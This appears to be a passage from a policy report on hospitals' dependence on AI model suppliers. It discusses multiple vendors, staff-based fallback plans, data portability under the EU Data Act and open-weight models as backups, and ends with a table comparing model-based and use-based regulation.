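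Buying the same model from several sellers helps even less against a government order. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5 through their clouds, and it disappeared from all three. A second supplier may be overwhelmed if too many customers switch to it at once. ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all had outages on 4 June 2024, and some reporters suspected that people leaving ChatGPT had overloaded the other two. Models from different makers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so a second supplier is a better defence against outages than against errors.

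A fallback plan can rely on staff instead of another model. A hospital with enough staff could replace the summariser by going back to reading the notes, and nurses could replace the sepsis alarm with a paper checklist. Hospitals should practise these plans, because one that worked when the software was new may fail once the staff who remember the old routine have left. Practice takes staff time, so small hospitals may skip it unless a regulator or insurer requires it.

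Portability, the ability to take data and settings to another supplier, makes switching easier. The EU's Data Act has required many cloud services to help customers switch since September 2025, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. This should help a hospital move its documents. It helps an application maker less if it fine-tuned a model through the model maker's online service, because the model maker normally keeps the resulting weights. The application maker can easily copy its prompts, but it would still have to repeat its clinical tests on the new model.

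Published weights give the most protection against being cut off. Neither Alibaba nor a foreign government can switch off the Brussels hospital's copy of Qwen. Some European lawmakers reacted to the Fable order by calling for the EU to secure its own AI, and open models are one way to do that. But the hospital has to maintain its own server, and it doesn't control whether Alibaba publishes the next version. For a small hospital, an open model could be a sensible backup for the most important tasks, even if too expensive or not good enough for everyday use.

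Most of these remedies work under either approach, but regulators would need to apply them to different weaknesses:

| Approach | Reliance on few suppliers | Market power | Government leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based regulation | Can prevent failures at the source, but low thresholds may leave fewer models | Little effect with a high threshold; favours large developers with a low one | High, because one order can reach every user of an online model |
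| Use-based regulation | Can require fallback plans, but new approvals make switching slower | Favours vendors with many products and large deployers, unless small firms get help | Spread among regulators, but high for a widely shared product |
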